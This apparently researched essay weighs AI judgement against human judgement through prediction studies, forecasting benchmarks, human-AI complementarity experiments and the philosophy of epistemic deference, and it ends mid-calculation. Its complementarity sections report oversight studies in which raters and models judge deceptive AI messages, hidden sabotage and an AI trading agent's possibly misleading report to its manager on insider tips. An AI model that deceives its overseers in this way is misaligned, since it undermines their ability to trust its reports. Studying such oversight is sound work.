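# Sharing decisions with AI that judges better than people: deference, skill and authority

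## Where does AI judge better than people, and where does it not?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now estimate quantities, predict events and choose between options when nobody can look up the answer, work that people used to regard as a matter of judgement. They have beaten physicians on difficult diagnostic cases, predicted better than judges which released defendants will miss a court date, and proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. Hospitals, courts, companies and private users therefore have to decide when to accept an AI's judgement, when to overrule it, and who makes the final decision. Psychologists were comparing experts with simple formulas before electronic computers existed, and their results still shape how people think about these questions.

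### Accuracy, credibility and authority

Arguments about AI judgement often confuse three questions, one of which is whether the AI is more accurate than a person. Suppose a woman drives to the station every morning with a navigation app running, and over a year the app predicts her arrival time more accurately than she does. The app would be more accurate even if she never looked at the screen.

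How credible the app is to her this morning depends on what she knows of its record and on whether this morning resembles the mornings in that record. If she had installed it an hour ago, it would be just as accurate, but she would have much less reason to believe it. Philosophers call a source an epistemic authority when it is so much better placed than you on a subject that its judgment gives you strong reason to believe it.

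Decision-making authority, the recognised power to settle what will be done, is a separate matter. The driver may take the slow road along the river because she likes it, and even a passenger who knows the city better than she and the app together has no right to grab the wheel. Nearly all measurements in this field are of accuracy, and drawing conclusions from them about what anyone should believe, let alone who should decide, takes further argument.

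### Bias and noise

One well-documented limit on human judgement is the small size of working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment. George Miller put its capacity at about seven items in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), and Nelson Cowan lowered the figure to about four in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001). An admissions tutor with ten facts about an applicant therefore cannot weigh them all at once. She attends to a few, and may attend to a different few later in the day.

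Bias is error that leans in one direction. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65.

Noise is variation in judgments of the same case, either between people or by one person on different days. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein described an insurance company whose underwriters priced identical cases independently. Two underwriters' prices typically differed by 55% of their average, as when one asks $9,500 and another $16,700. Executives had expected a difference closer to 10%.

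The two kinds of error add up in a simple way if one scores judgements by their squared distance from the truth:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Here bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. If the right premium is 100 and three underwriters quote 90, 110 and 130, their errors are −10, 10 and 30. The bias is 10, which contributes 100 when squared, and the scatter around their average of 110 contributes about 267. Most of the total of about 367 is therefore noise, although the underwriters also charge too much on average. A fixed formula always gives the same answer for the same case, so its noise term is zero, though it may be badly biased.

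### Clinical and statistical prediction

Paul Meehl, a Minnesota psychologist who also treated patients, brought the early comparisons together in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In clinical prediction, an expert combines the information in his or her head, while in statistical prediction a rule or table combines it. Meehl found 16 to 20 studies, depending on how one counts, that compared the two methods on outcomes such as success in training, parole violation and recovery from psychosis. In all but one, the statistical method did about as well as the experts or better.

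Even a crude formula can predict better than people do. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes showed that the choice of weights matters little in a linear model, which multiplies each piece of information by a weight and adds up the results. In one of his examples, 80 judges predicted the first-year grades of 90 graduate students at the University of Illinois from ten facts about each student. The judges' predictions correlated with the real grades at 0.33 on average, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Researchers then fitted a linear model to each judge's predictions, without using the real grades. These models reached 0.50, presumably because they applied each judge's policy consistently. A model that gave all ten facts equal weight reached 0.60.

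Equal weights work because the facts tend to go together. A student with better test scores also tends to have better marks, so almost any sensible sum ranks the students in roughly the right order. People were needed to pick the ten facts and to know which direction was good for each, but they were poor at adding the facts up.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000), the standard meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) on this question, covers 136 comparisons of human judges with mechanical methods, such as formulas, in medicine, psychology and education. The mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. By the simplest tally, the human judges were clearly better in eight studies, and the other 128 were divided almost evenly between those where the mechanical method was better and ties. The judges' experience made no appreciable difference.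 The ties deserve more attention than they usually get, because they mean that experts did as well as the mechanical method in nearly half the studies. In those cases, the argument for the mechanical method is that it is cheaper and more consistent.

### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the best-known argument for overruling a formula. In his example, an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. That fact is reason enough to drop the estimate, but the equation has no term for it because broken legs are too rare to have appeared in the data behind it.

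The example is convincing because the fact is certain and its effect is obvious, which is seldom true in real cases. Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who are free to make exceptions make too many of them, because they start to treat a patient's manner or an odd detail in the history as if it were as decisive as a broken leg. An equation with three variables misses everything else, but a language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text) can read the doctor's note along with the rest of the file. The person's advantage then shrinks to facts that never reached the machine, such as what someone saw in the room or heard on the telephone.

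Experts sometimes know things that they cannot put into a formula. Kahneman had spent his career studying the errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and nurses whose intuitions saved lives. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must contain stable regularities between the cues a person can notice and what happens next, and the person must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not. Because these forecasters and stock pickers feel just as sure of themselves, Kahneman and Klein advised against using confidence as a guide. They also noted that algorithms can use regularities too weak for a person to learn, so a machine may judge well even where experts do not meet the conditions.

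### Forecasting

Political and economic forecasts can be checked against events, which allows a more recent comparison between AI and people. The human standard is the superforecaster, someone who finished near the top of large forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's running test. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, generates sub-questions, searches for recent information, gathers forecasts from several models and has another model analyse the reasoning before it gives a probability. The comparison between Cassi's system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that chance alone would often produce a gap that large between equally good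 forecasters. The test therefore found no significant difference, but it did not show that the two are equally good.

ForecastBench contains two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from templates and public statistics, such as share prices or counts of armed conflict, and AI systems had already matched superforecasters on these in May. Market questions come from platforms where people bet on or predict particular events, and Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on them. Only that spring, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* had reported a Brier score on market questions of 0.059 for the best AI and 0.039 for superforecasters. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, so lower is better.

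Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its reply to the July result, *Not So Fast*, makes points that have merit regardless. The human baseline dates from 2024, and the institute concedes that extrapolating from it gets less reliable with time. Those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and revise are known to do better. Entrants also see the current market price on market questions, and the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated with those prices at 0.994.

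In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous blogger Dominus (2026) followed up the last point using results from ForecastBench. It had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August, and 442 of them had scored worse than the market price they were shown. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that none had beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. This weakens the case for AI skill, but also the case for human skill, since on these questions both may be doing little more than matching the market.

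Other evidence still puts the best people slightly ahead. Scott Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), extended a trend line from the forecasting platform Metaculus, allowed for the benefit of specialised forecasting software, and estimated that the best AI systems would score about 31 points, against 36 for top professionals. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* trial on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market. On this evidence, the best AI systems forecast about as well as a superforecaster working alone in 2024, at least when they have plenty of data or a market price to use. Nobody has yet run a comparable public test against teams of superforecasters on the questions that governments and firms ask.

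### Choosing what to research

AI has come further in judging how to run an experiment than in judging which experiment is worth running. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) cited broader analyses according to which AI now exceeds a human expert baseline in "experimental research taste". In their own test, they compared AI proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his but mostly failed to pick better questions.

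*IdeaTaste* (2026), a much larger comparison, supports the same conclusion. It gave six models the research literature as of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The proposals matched the researchers' topics and methods but rarely their concrete approaches. Experts who reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success.

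AI falls furthest short of human judgment in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two research proposals experienced safety researchers would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preferences an estimated 77% of the time, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

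With 92 pairs, a score can vary by about ten points either way by luck, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both rank among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Each proposal answered a short prompt, and Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much credit for answering the prompt well, although the instructions told them not to. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts, which implies that it got only about four of the remaining 18 right, whose proposals shared a prompt. Removing the prompt raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Reversing the order of the two proposals also shifted models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 points, a kind of noise that a fixed formula avoids.

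The human figure also needs some care, because the researchers had discussed their judgements first. Before discussion, they agreed with one another 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. A reader pointed out in the online comments on *TASTE* that the models had no such discussion. One of the benchmark's creators replied that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked their judgements over.

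### Guessing

A source that is often right can still be hard to trust if it sounds the same when it is wrong. Part of the remedy is calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A calibrated source is right on 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence. A cruder remedy is to say "I don't know". The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models fail to do this by taking the questions a model did not answer correctly and calculating the share it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. Leading models differ widely on this measure.

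The rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions a model gets right. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly at six of the other ten has a guessing rate of 60%, yet it gives only six false answers. A weaker model that answers 40 correctly and guesses wrongly at six of the other 60 also gives six false answers, but its rate is 10%. The rate is still important for judging how a model handles hard questions, where users are most likely to miss a bluff.

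Companies also publish their own error figures, which can change quickly. OpenAI listed a "hallucination rate" of 4.2% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra on its launch page in September 2026 and changed it to 2% the same afternoon, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance.

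### What an accuracy score leaves out

The choice of test cases can decide the result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The choice of cases can also make people look better than they are. *TASTE* dropped the close calls, so its 77% figure is little evidence of how well researchers choose between two decent proposals, which is the choice they more often face.

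*TASTE* scores models on agreement with experts, who may be wrong, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which ones succeed. A model with better judgement than the ten researchers would lose marks where it disagreed with them. SoundnessBench (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models can spot unsound methods in 1,099 real research proposals, has a similar difficulty. Its labels come from peer reviewers' assessments, and experts judged 327 of the proposals as a further check. *IdeaTaste* found that the proposals whose ideas no human paper shared got the worst reviews. This is some evidence against the idea that models are simply ahead of human researchers, but the reviewers were human experts too, and might share their colleagues' blind spots.

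Even with perfect labels, a score measures only the goal its designers chose. The Illinois models predicted grades, but a department may care more about originality, or about who will make a good teacher. The Brier score gives failing to predict a war the same weight as failing to predict a football result. Over a decade with one flood, a warning service that catches it but raises two false alarms a year will score worse than a service that never issues a warning. People living by the river may still reasonably prefer the first service.

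## Does a person working with an AI decide better than the AI alone?

Many organisations that use AI for judgement have the AI give an opinion and a person make the decision, hoping that the two together will do better than either alone. Researchers call that result complementarity, and it is a demanding standard. If an AI is right on 90% of cases and a person with its help is right on 85%, the help may have greatly improved the person's decisions, but the organisation would make fewer mistakes by using the AI alone.

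### Opportunity and risk

Complementarity depends on the two making different mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured the room for it with two quantities:

opportunity = share of cases where the person is right and the AI is wrong

risk = share of cases where the person is wrong and the AI is right

Routing means using a rule that sends each case either to a person or to an AI. A perfect router would pick the right answer whenever at least one of the two had it. It would therefore get everything the AI gets right plus the opportunity, which is the same as everything the person gets right plus the risk:

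accuracy of perfect routing = AI's accuracy + opportunity = person's accuracy + risk

So perfect routing beats the AI by the opportunity and the person by the risk. It beats the better of the two by the smaller of these amounts.

Shi and colleagues put the same questions to crowd workers, in committees of three that decided by vote, and to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the company Anthropic. The results fall into four groups:

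| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Perfect routing would reach 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%, well above either source alone. People were right on 36.7% of the model's errors, compared with 62.5% of questions in general, presumably because questions that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, they would have been right on 62.5% of its errors, and the opportunity would have been about 21.7% instead of 12.7%.

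In practice, a router also sends a person some cases where they replace the AI's right answer with a wrong one. Routing beats the AI alone only if it sends the person more cases where they correct the AI's mistake than cases where they introduce one.

Perfect routing gives the best result possible from choosing between two finished answers, but a person and an AI working together can sometimes do better. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a team's answer need not match either member's. If a house is worth 100, and a surveyor estimates 90 while the software estimates 120, their average of 105 is closer than either estimate.

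### Beating people and beating the better of the two

In early experiments, people and AI working together seldom did better than either alone, a result called complementarity. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, so that studies with different measures could be compared. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

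On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). An organisation can only choose the stronger one if it knows in advance which that is, and many have never measured it.

The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI did better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One research team tested both situations with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. On identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

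Malone's explanation, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The experiments did not test this hypothesis directly, but it fits their design. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the combination could be only as good as that person's choices between their own judgment and the AI's.

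The result also depended on the kind of task. Combinations of a person and an AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options, but better by 0.19 when people created something, such as a text or an image. The gain rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work has routine parts that a person can hand over to the AI, while in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each answered the whole question. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of a task in advance, too few to show whether that works better.

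These studies appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and most used AI systems much simpler than today's language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect, which gave some reason to think the penalty was fading. The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they had AI agents find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. Leaving out unusual experiments reduced that loss to 0.20.

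Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in the new analysis come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest show whether AI helps people, so they cannot show whether adding a person improves on the AI alone. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

### Tests of routing

Routing uses a rule to choose between two opinions, instead of leaving the choice to a person who might choose badly. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,886 questions on knowledge, facts, long documents and detecting deception. They compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with more than 420 paid volunteers, excluded a set of questions that the model almost always got right, and used part of the rest to tune their routing rules.

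On the 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of people was right 49.9% of the time. The best rule for routing each question to either the model or people reached 69.3%. That is a gain of 0.4 points, or about four questions, and the researchers estimated that their study had only a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so even perfect routing would have gained less than nine points over the model alone.

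The mistakes did follow a pattern. When judging whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, people detected social manipulation and signs of everyday fraud, while the model detected technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. A good enough router could have used this difference to assign cases.

Shi and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on the earlier study, tried again with a larger set of tasks and more methods. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions related to the oversight of AI systems. Depending on the question, raters judged whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, or which of two replies a user had preferred. The researchers tested routing and also whether AI help could make the raters judge better.

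### Assistance and shared errors

One form of help showed raters three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and with a short reason for each. Total accuracy hardly changed, but this hid two large movements in opposite directions:

| Raters' accuracy | Without help | With Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions Sonnet got right | 76% | 84% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
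| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |

Raters with help agreed with Sonnet more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. A person can improve on Sonnet only where it is wrong, and the opportunity to do so fell from 12.7% without help to about 7.1% with it. A perfect router would therefore have gained more from people who had received no help.

The other form of help used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to divide a question into parts. It filled in the parts where its confidence was high and left the rest to the rater. Total accuracy rose by two percentage points to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Raters often had little left to fill in. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, and the raters mostly reviewed its work.

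One question concerned an AI trading agent that bought shares after receiving tips from an insider. The agent told its manager that it had considered the tips but had not acted on them directly. According to the answer key, this was not deceptive because the report disclosed the tips, and all three raters who worked without help agreed. Sonnet judged the report deceptive, and so did all three raters who saw its suggestions, even though those suggestions included the right answer. Sonnet's confidence was low enough for a router to pass the question to people, but this would have corrected the answer only if those people had not seen Sonnet's suggestions.

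Xu and colleagues had found a milder version of the same problem. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, showing people its two likeliest answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Almost all of the reliable improvement came on questions the model had got right. These results show that people can become less useful as a check on the model even as their accuracy rises.

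Shi and colleagues' raters were crowd workers, and experts might catch more errors or yield less easily. The researchers also chose sets of questions on which a screening model scored below 70%, since a set that models nearly always get right leaves little room for improvement. In ordinary work, models may do much better, so the opportunity for improvement could be far smaller than 12.7%.

Raters with and without help were not randomly assigned but took part in separate studies, so the two groups may have differed. On some factual questions, the models could also search the web when tested alone but not when assisting raters. Accuracy on one set of these questions fell by 26 points with Sonnet's suggestions. Without that set, total accuracy would have risen by about one point instead of falling. But the set contained few of Sonnet's errors, so it cannot explain much of the drop in accuracy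 where Sonnet was wrong.

Sampura Research, the non-profit behind the study, had reason to hope for better results. Former Google DeepMind researchers founded it, with an initial grant of $11 million, to develop complementarity for the oversight of AI.

### Why confidence was a poor guide

The obvious way to route questions is to use the AI's answer when its confidence is high and a person's answer when it is low. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of questions, models, raters and confidence measures. Even when they used the routing rule that scored best on the test for each combination, the average result was 0.3 points worse than using the better source alone. The most successful pairing, Sonnet with unassisted raters, gained about one point across all test questions, while perfect routing would have gained twelve.

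Part of the problem is that confidence only weakly separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing. It was 73% for Sonnet's stated confidence, 68% for Gemini's, and 64% for people, whose confidence was measured by agreement among the three raters. In Xu and colleagues' tests on deception, the model's confidence was no better than guessing.

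Better calibration does not necessarily help. A model that gives every answer 65% confidence and is right 65% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless to a router because it never varies. Shi and colleagues adjusted the models' confidence to match their accuracy more closely across all questions, but this did little to show which answers were wrong.

A router must also predict whether the person would do better than the AI, since people may not do better even when the AI is uncertain. The researchers asked Sonnet each question five times and looked at the questions where its answers varied most. When a person and Sonnet disagreed on one of these questions and one of them was right, it was the person in 33 of 50 cases on cultural knowledge, but in only 11 of 28 on a set of reasoning puzzles, which had confused people as well as Sonnet.

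The most worrying errors are those an AI makes with full confidence. Sonnet accepted some unsafe instructions to the household robot that people correctly refused. In 39 of these cases, Sonnet had given the same wrong answer all five times, so a rule based on consistency kept its answer and discarded the people's.

Shi and colleagues also tried routing by subject matter. They listed the kinds of question on which people had done better in Xu and colleagues' study and had a language model use the list to assign each new question. This did no better than always using the AI, which suggests that people's advantages on one set of tasks may not carry over to another.

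Routing by confidence has worked in at least one narrower setting. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied people and an AI checking the facts in AI-written text. Combining their ratings according to the AI's confidence gave better results than either source alone. People relied on the AI too much when they saw its explanation, confidence and verdict, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence. A person who sees the evidence without the verdict still has to reach a conclusion, and so may keep more of the independence that complementarity depends on.

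### Conversation

In most of these experiments, the AI gave its advice and the person accepted or rejected it. Conversation may work better. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while talking to a language model. Alone, people were right on 55.5% of questions and OpenAI's GPT-4o on 71%. Talking to GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 points, to above what the model scored alone. Even Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that scored 39% alone, raised people's accuracy by 16 points.

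People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they cannot simply have been copying its answers. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received written advice and explanations but could not reply. In that experiment, people who received advice did worse than people who did not on every question the AI got wrong.

The people who did best alone were not always those who did best with AI. People who were good at inferring what the AI knew were no better at solving problems by themselves, but they worked better with the AI and their questions drew better answers from it. Some of the gain from adding a person may therefore come from skilful prompting, which makes it less clear what "the AI alone" means. The result comes from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, which are now old models, and it may not hold for current ones. A newer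 model that needs less prompting might leave less for the person to add.

Conversation can also lead a person away from a right answer. *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method to limit this. The person lists the answers that seem possible, and the AI returns a revised list, over as many rounds as the person wants. The person sets one limit on how often the AI may leave out a right answer they had listed, and another on how often it may fail to supply one they had missed. After each case, the method compares the lists with the true answer and becomes stricter or looser. Error rates stayed within the limits in a study with crowd workers and in simulated medical conversations. But the method needs the true answer soon after each decision, and a bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays.

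### How opportunity shrinks as AI improves

The formula for opportunity can be split into two factors:

opportunity = AI's error rate × share of those errors that people get right

In Shi and colleagues' data this is 34.7% × 36.7% = 12.7%. Suppose that the AI improves while people stay at 62.5% accuracy and still get 36.7% of its errors right:

| AI's accuracy | Opportunity | Risk | Share of one-sided cases where the person is right |
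|---|---|---|---|
| 65.3% | 12.7% | 15.5% | 45% |
| 90% | 3.7% | 31.2% | 11% |
| 98% | 0.7% | 36.2% | 2% |

The last column covers only the cases where exactly one of the two is right. When the AI is 65.3% accurate, the person is right in close to half of these cases. When it is 98% accurate, the person is right in only one in fifty, and a router would have to find those cases using signals that worked poorly even when the split was nearly equal. The cases where only the person is right, 0.7% of the total, could still be worth finding if the AI's errors in them were very harmful or if there were enough decisions. A million decisions would include about 7,300 such errors.

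The calculation assumes that people will keep catching the same share of the AI's errors, but that share could fall or rise. It could fall if the remaining errors are on the hardest cases, where people fail too, or rise if they are odd lapses that any attentive person would notice.

Private information, meaning facts that the person has and the AI lacks, could keep the opportunity open for longer. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, built a mathematical model of this. They define the value of information as the amount by which it would reduce expected losses if someone used it perfectly. People use it imperfectly, so a person with AI help beats the AI alone only when:

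added value of the person's information > loss from combining the two badly

They study double counting, the mistake of treating the same evidence as if it were new. Suppose a loan officer starts with even odds that an applicant will default, and the applicant's accounts make default four times as likely as repayment. She should put the chance of default at 80%. If software has read the same accounts and reached the same conclusion, she has learned nothing new. If she treats its verdict as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, and puts the chance at 94%.

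In the model, the best arrangement depends on how much the AI's information overlaps with the person's. With little overlap, the two together do best until the AI becomes very strong. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and working together is best only once the AI has improved. With heavy overlap, working together is never best, and the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone. If people never get better at using the AI's advice, the AI alone eventually does best in all three cases. That conclusion depends on people continuing to double count the information they share with the AI, because a person who combined the information perfectly could never do worse for having more of it.

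A person with no private information can still help if their errors differ from the AI's. Shi and colleagues' raters were less accurate overall than Gemini, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight sets of questions. Perfect routing between the two models would have reached 74.9% accuracy on the test questions, compared with 78.1% for perfect routing between Gemini and people and 79.1% between Sonnet and people. A second AI would offer the same advantage if its errors differed from Sonnet's as much as the raters' did, but Gemini and Sonnet shared many mistakes even though they came from different companies.

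## When should a person accept an AI's verdict over their own?

An archivist thinks a letter her library is considering buying is a forgery. An AI that has analysed a photograph of the letter judges it genuine, and over the past year the AI has made fewer mistakes than she has. Philosophers discussed such conflicts long before AI, usually with a doctor or a physicist in the AI's place. They ask when epistemic deference is rational, meaning when a person should believe something because a better-placed source says it. The answer does not settle who may act on the belief, since the library can let the archivist decide whether to buy the letter whatever she ought to believe about it.

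### Can an AI be an authority?

Jäger (2022), in the survey *Epistemic Authority*, defines an epistemic authority relative to a particular person. The authority must be substantially better placed than that person in some field and able and willing to help, and the person must correctly believe this. A source that is right 80% of the time would not normally be an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time, because the gap is too small. A grandmother who knows a little about how fish breathe can be an authority for her grandchild without being an expert.

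Many definitions also require beliefs and an intention to inform, which AI systems may lack. The philosopher Rico Hauswald proposed dropping those requirements. On his account, which Mizrahi (2025) quotes in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, a user defers to a language model by treating its outputs as strong enough signs of truth to justify believing what they suggest. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that a tree's rings would then be an authority on the tree's age. Mizrahi objects that language models deserve no epistemic respect because they cannot take responsibility for what they produce. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that AI can be an expert, while Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that it can be a source of authority without being an expert.

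The archivist faces the same problem whoever is right about this. She can ask how much the AI's track record should change her mind without deciding whether it has beliefs, just as a person can have strong reason to believe a thermometer without respecting it.

### The track-record argument

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the track-record argument as part of a theory of political authority, and in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief. Suppose a source makes fewer mistakes than you do on a certain kind of question. If you always adopt its verdict, your error rate falls to the source's, but if you sometimes go by your own judgement instead, it will probably be between the two.

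Suppose the AI is right on 90% of letters and the archivist on 70%, and their mistakes are independent. They are then both right on 63% of letters and disagree on 34%. If she settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, she will be right on 63% plus half of 34%, or 80%. That is better than her own 70% but worse than the 90% she would get by always accepting the AI's verdict.

Zagzebski concluded that an authority's belief gives a person a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". On this view, called preemption, the archivist can still notice the odd slope of the handwriting, but she should stop counting it as evidence. Arnon Keren accepts preemption but doubts Zagzebski's argument for it. In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014), he argues that commands and beliefs differ too much for Raz's justification to carry over from one to the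 other.

The argument shows only that overruling the AI at random is a bad policy. If the archivist could tell when she was likely to be right and the AI wrong, she could overrule it only then and do better than 90%. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann gives a reason to think that laypeople usually cannot tell. He imagines a pupil, Sara, who learns that Einstein rejected the everyday idea that two events either are or are not simultaneous. Her experience supports the everyday idea, but Einstein had the same experience and took it into account. If she departs from his verdict because of it, her judgement will probably be worse than his, since he had all her evidence and was better at weighing it.

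Grundmann limits this argument to cases where Sara has no reason to think that she has evidence Einstein lacks, that his verdict rests on matters outside his field, or that the evidence allows more than one rational conclusion. He expects most exchanges between laypeople and experts to meet these conditions. Exchanges between professionals and AI may meet them less often, because the professional may have seen or heard something that nobody gave the AI.

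### The total evidence view

Jennifer Lackey, Jäger and Katherine Dormandy hold versions of the total evidence view, which says that a person should treat an authority's verdict as one weighty reason alongside their own. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot worked out that he should fly part of a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense and told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, without giving a reason. Bocheński obeyed, but he could not know whether the instructor had considered the reasons behind his plan.

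Dormandy (2017), in *Epistemic Authority: Preemption or Proper Basing?*, argues that a person who has good reasons for a belief but does not use them is less justified in holding it than they could be. If an AI judges a letter genuine and an archivist independently finds a record of its delivery, the verdict and the record together support the conclusion better than the verdict alone.

Defenders of preemption reply that people who keep their own reasons risk counting the same evidence twice, like the loan officer who treated the software's reading of an applicant's accounts as new evidence. Jäger answers that an authority's reliance on a reason is a separate fact from the reason itself, so a person can rationally count both. This answer is only partly convincing. The archivist does learn that the handwriting is good evidence if an expert relies on it, but once she has counted the expert's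 verdict, the handwriting adds little.

The two sides also disagree about what a layperson's own observation shows. Suppose an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, and a layperson looks at a clear sky and sees nothing. Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann accept that the layperson may trust her eyes, but they argue that the question no longer belongs to the astronomer's field once anyone can answer it by looking. Jäger points out that, oddly, the astronomer would then lose authority over the question even if the layperson did see the comet.

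### A disagreement in numbers

Probability theory can show how much a person's dissent should count. Suppose that half the letters are forgeries, and that the AI and the archivist are each as accurate on forgeries as on genuine letters. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right:

AI right, archivist wrong: 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27

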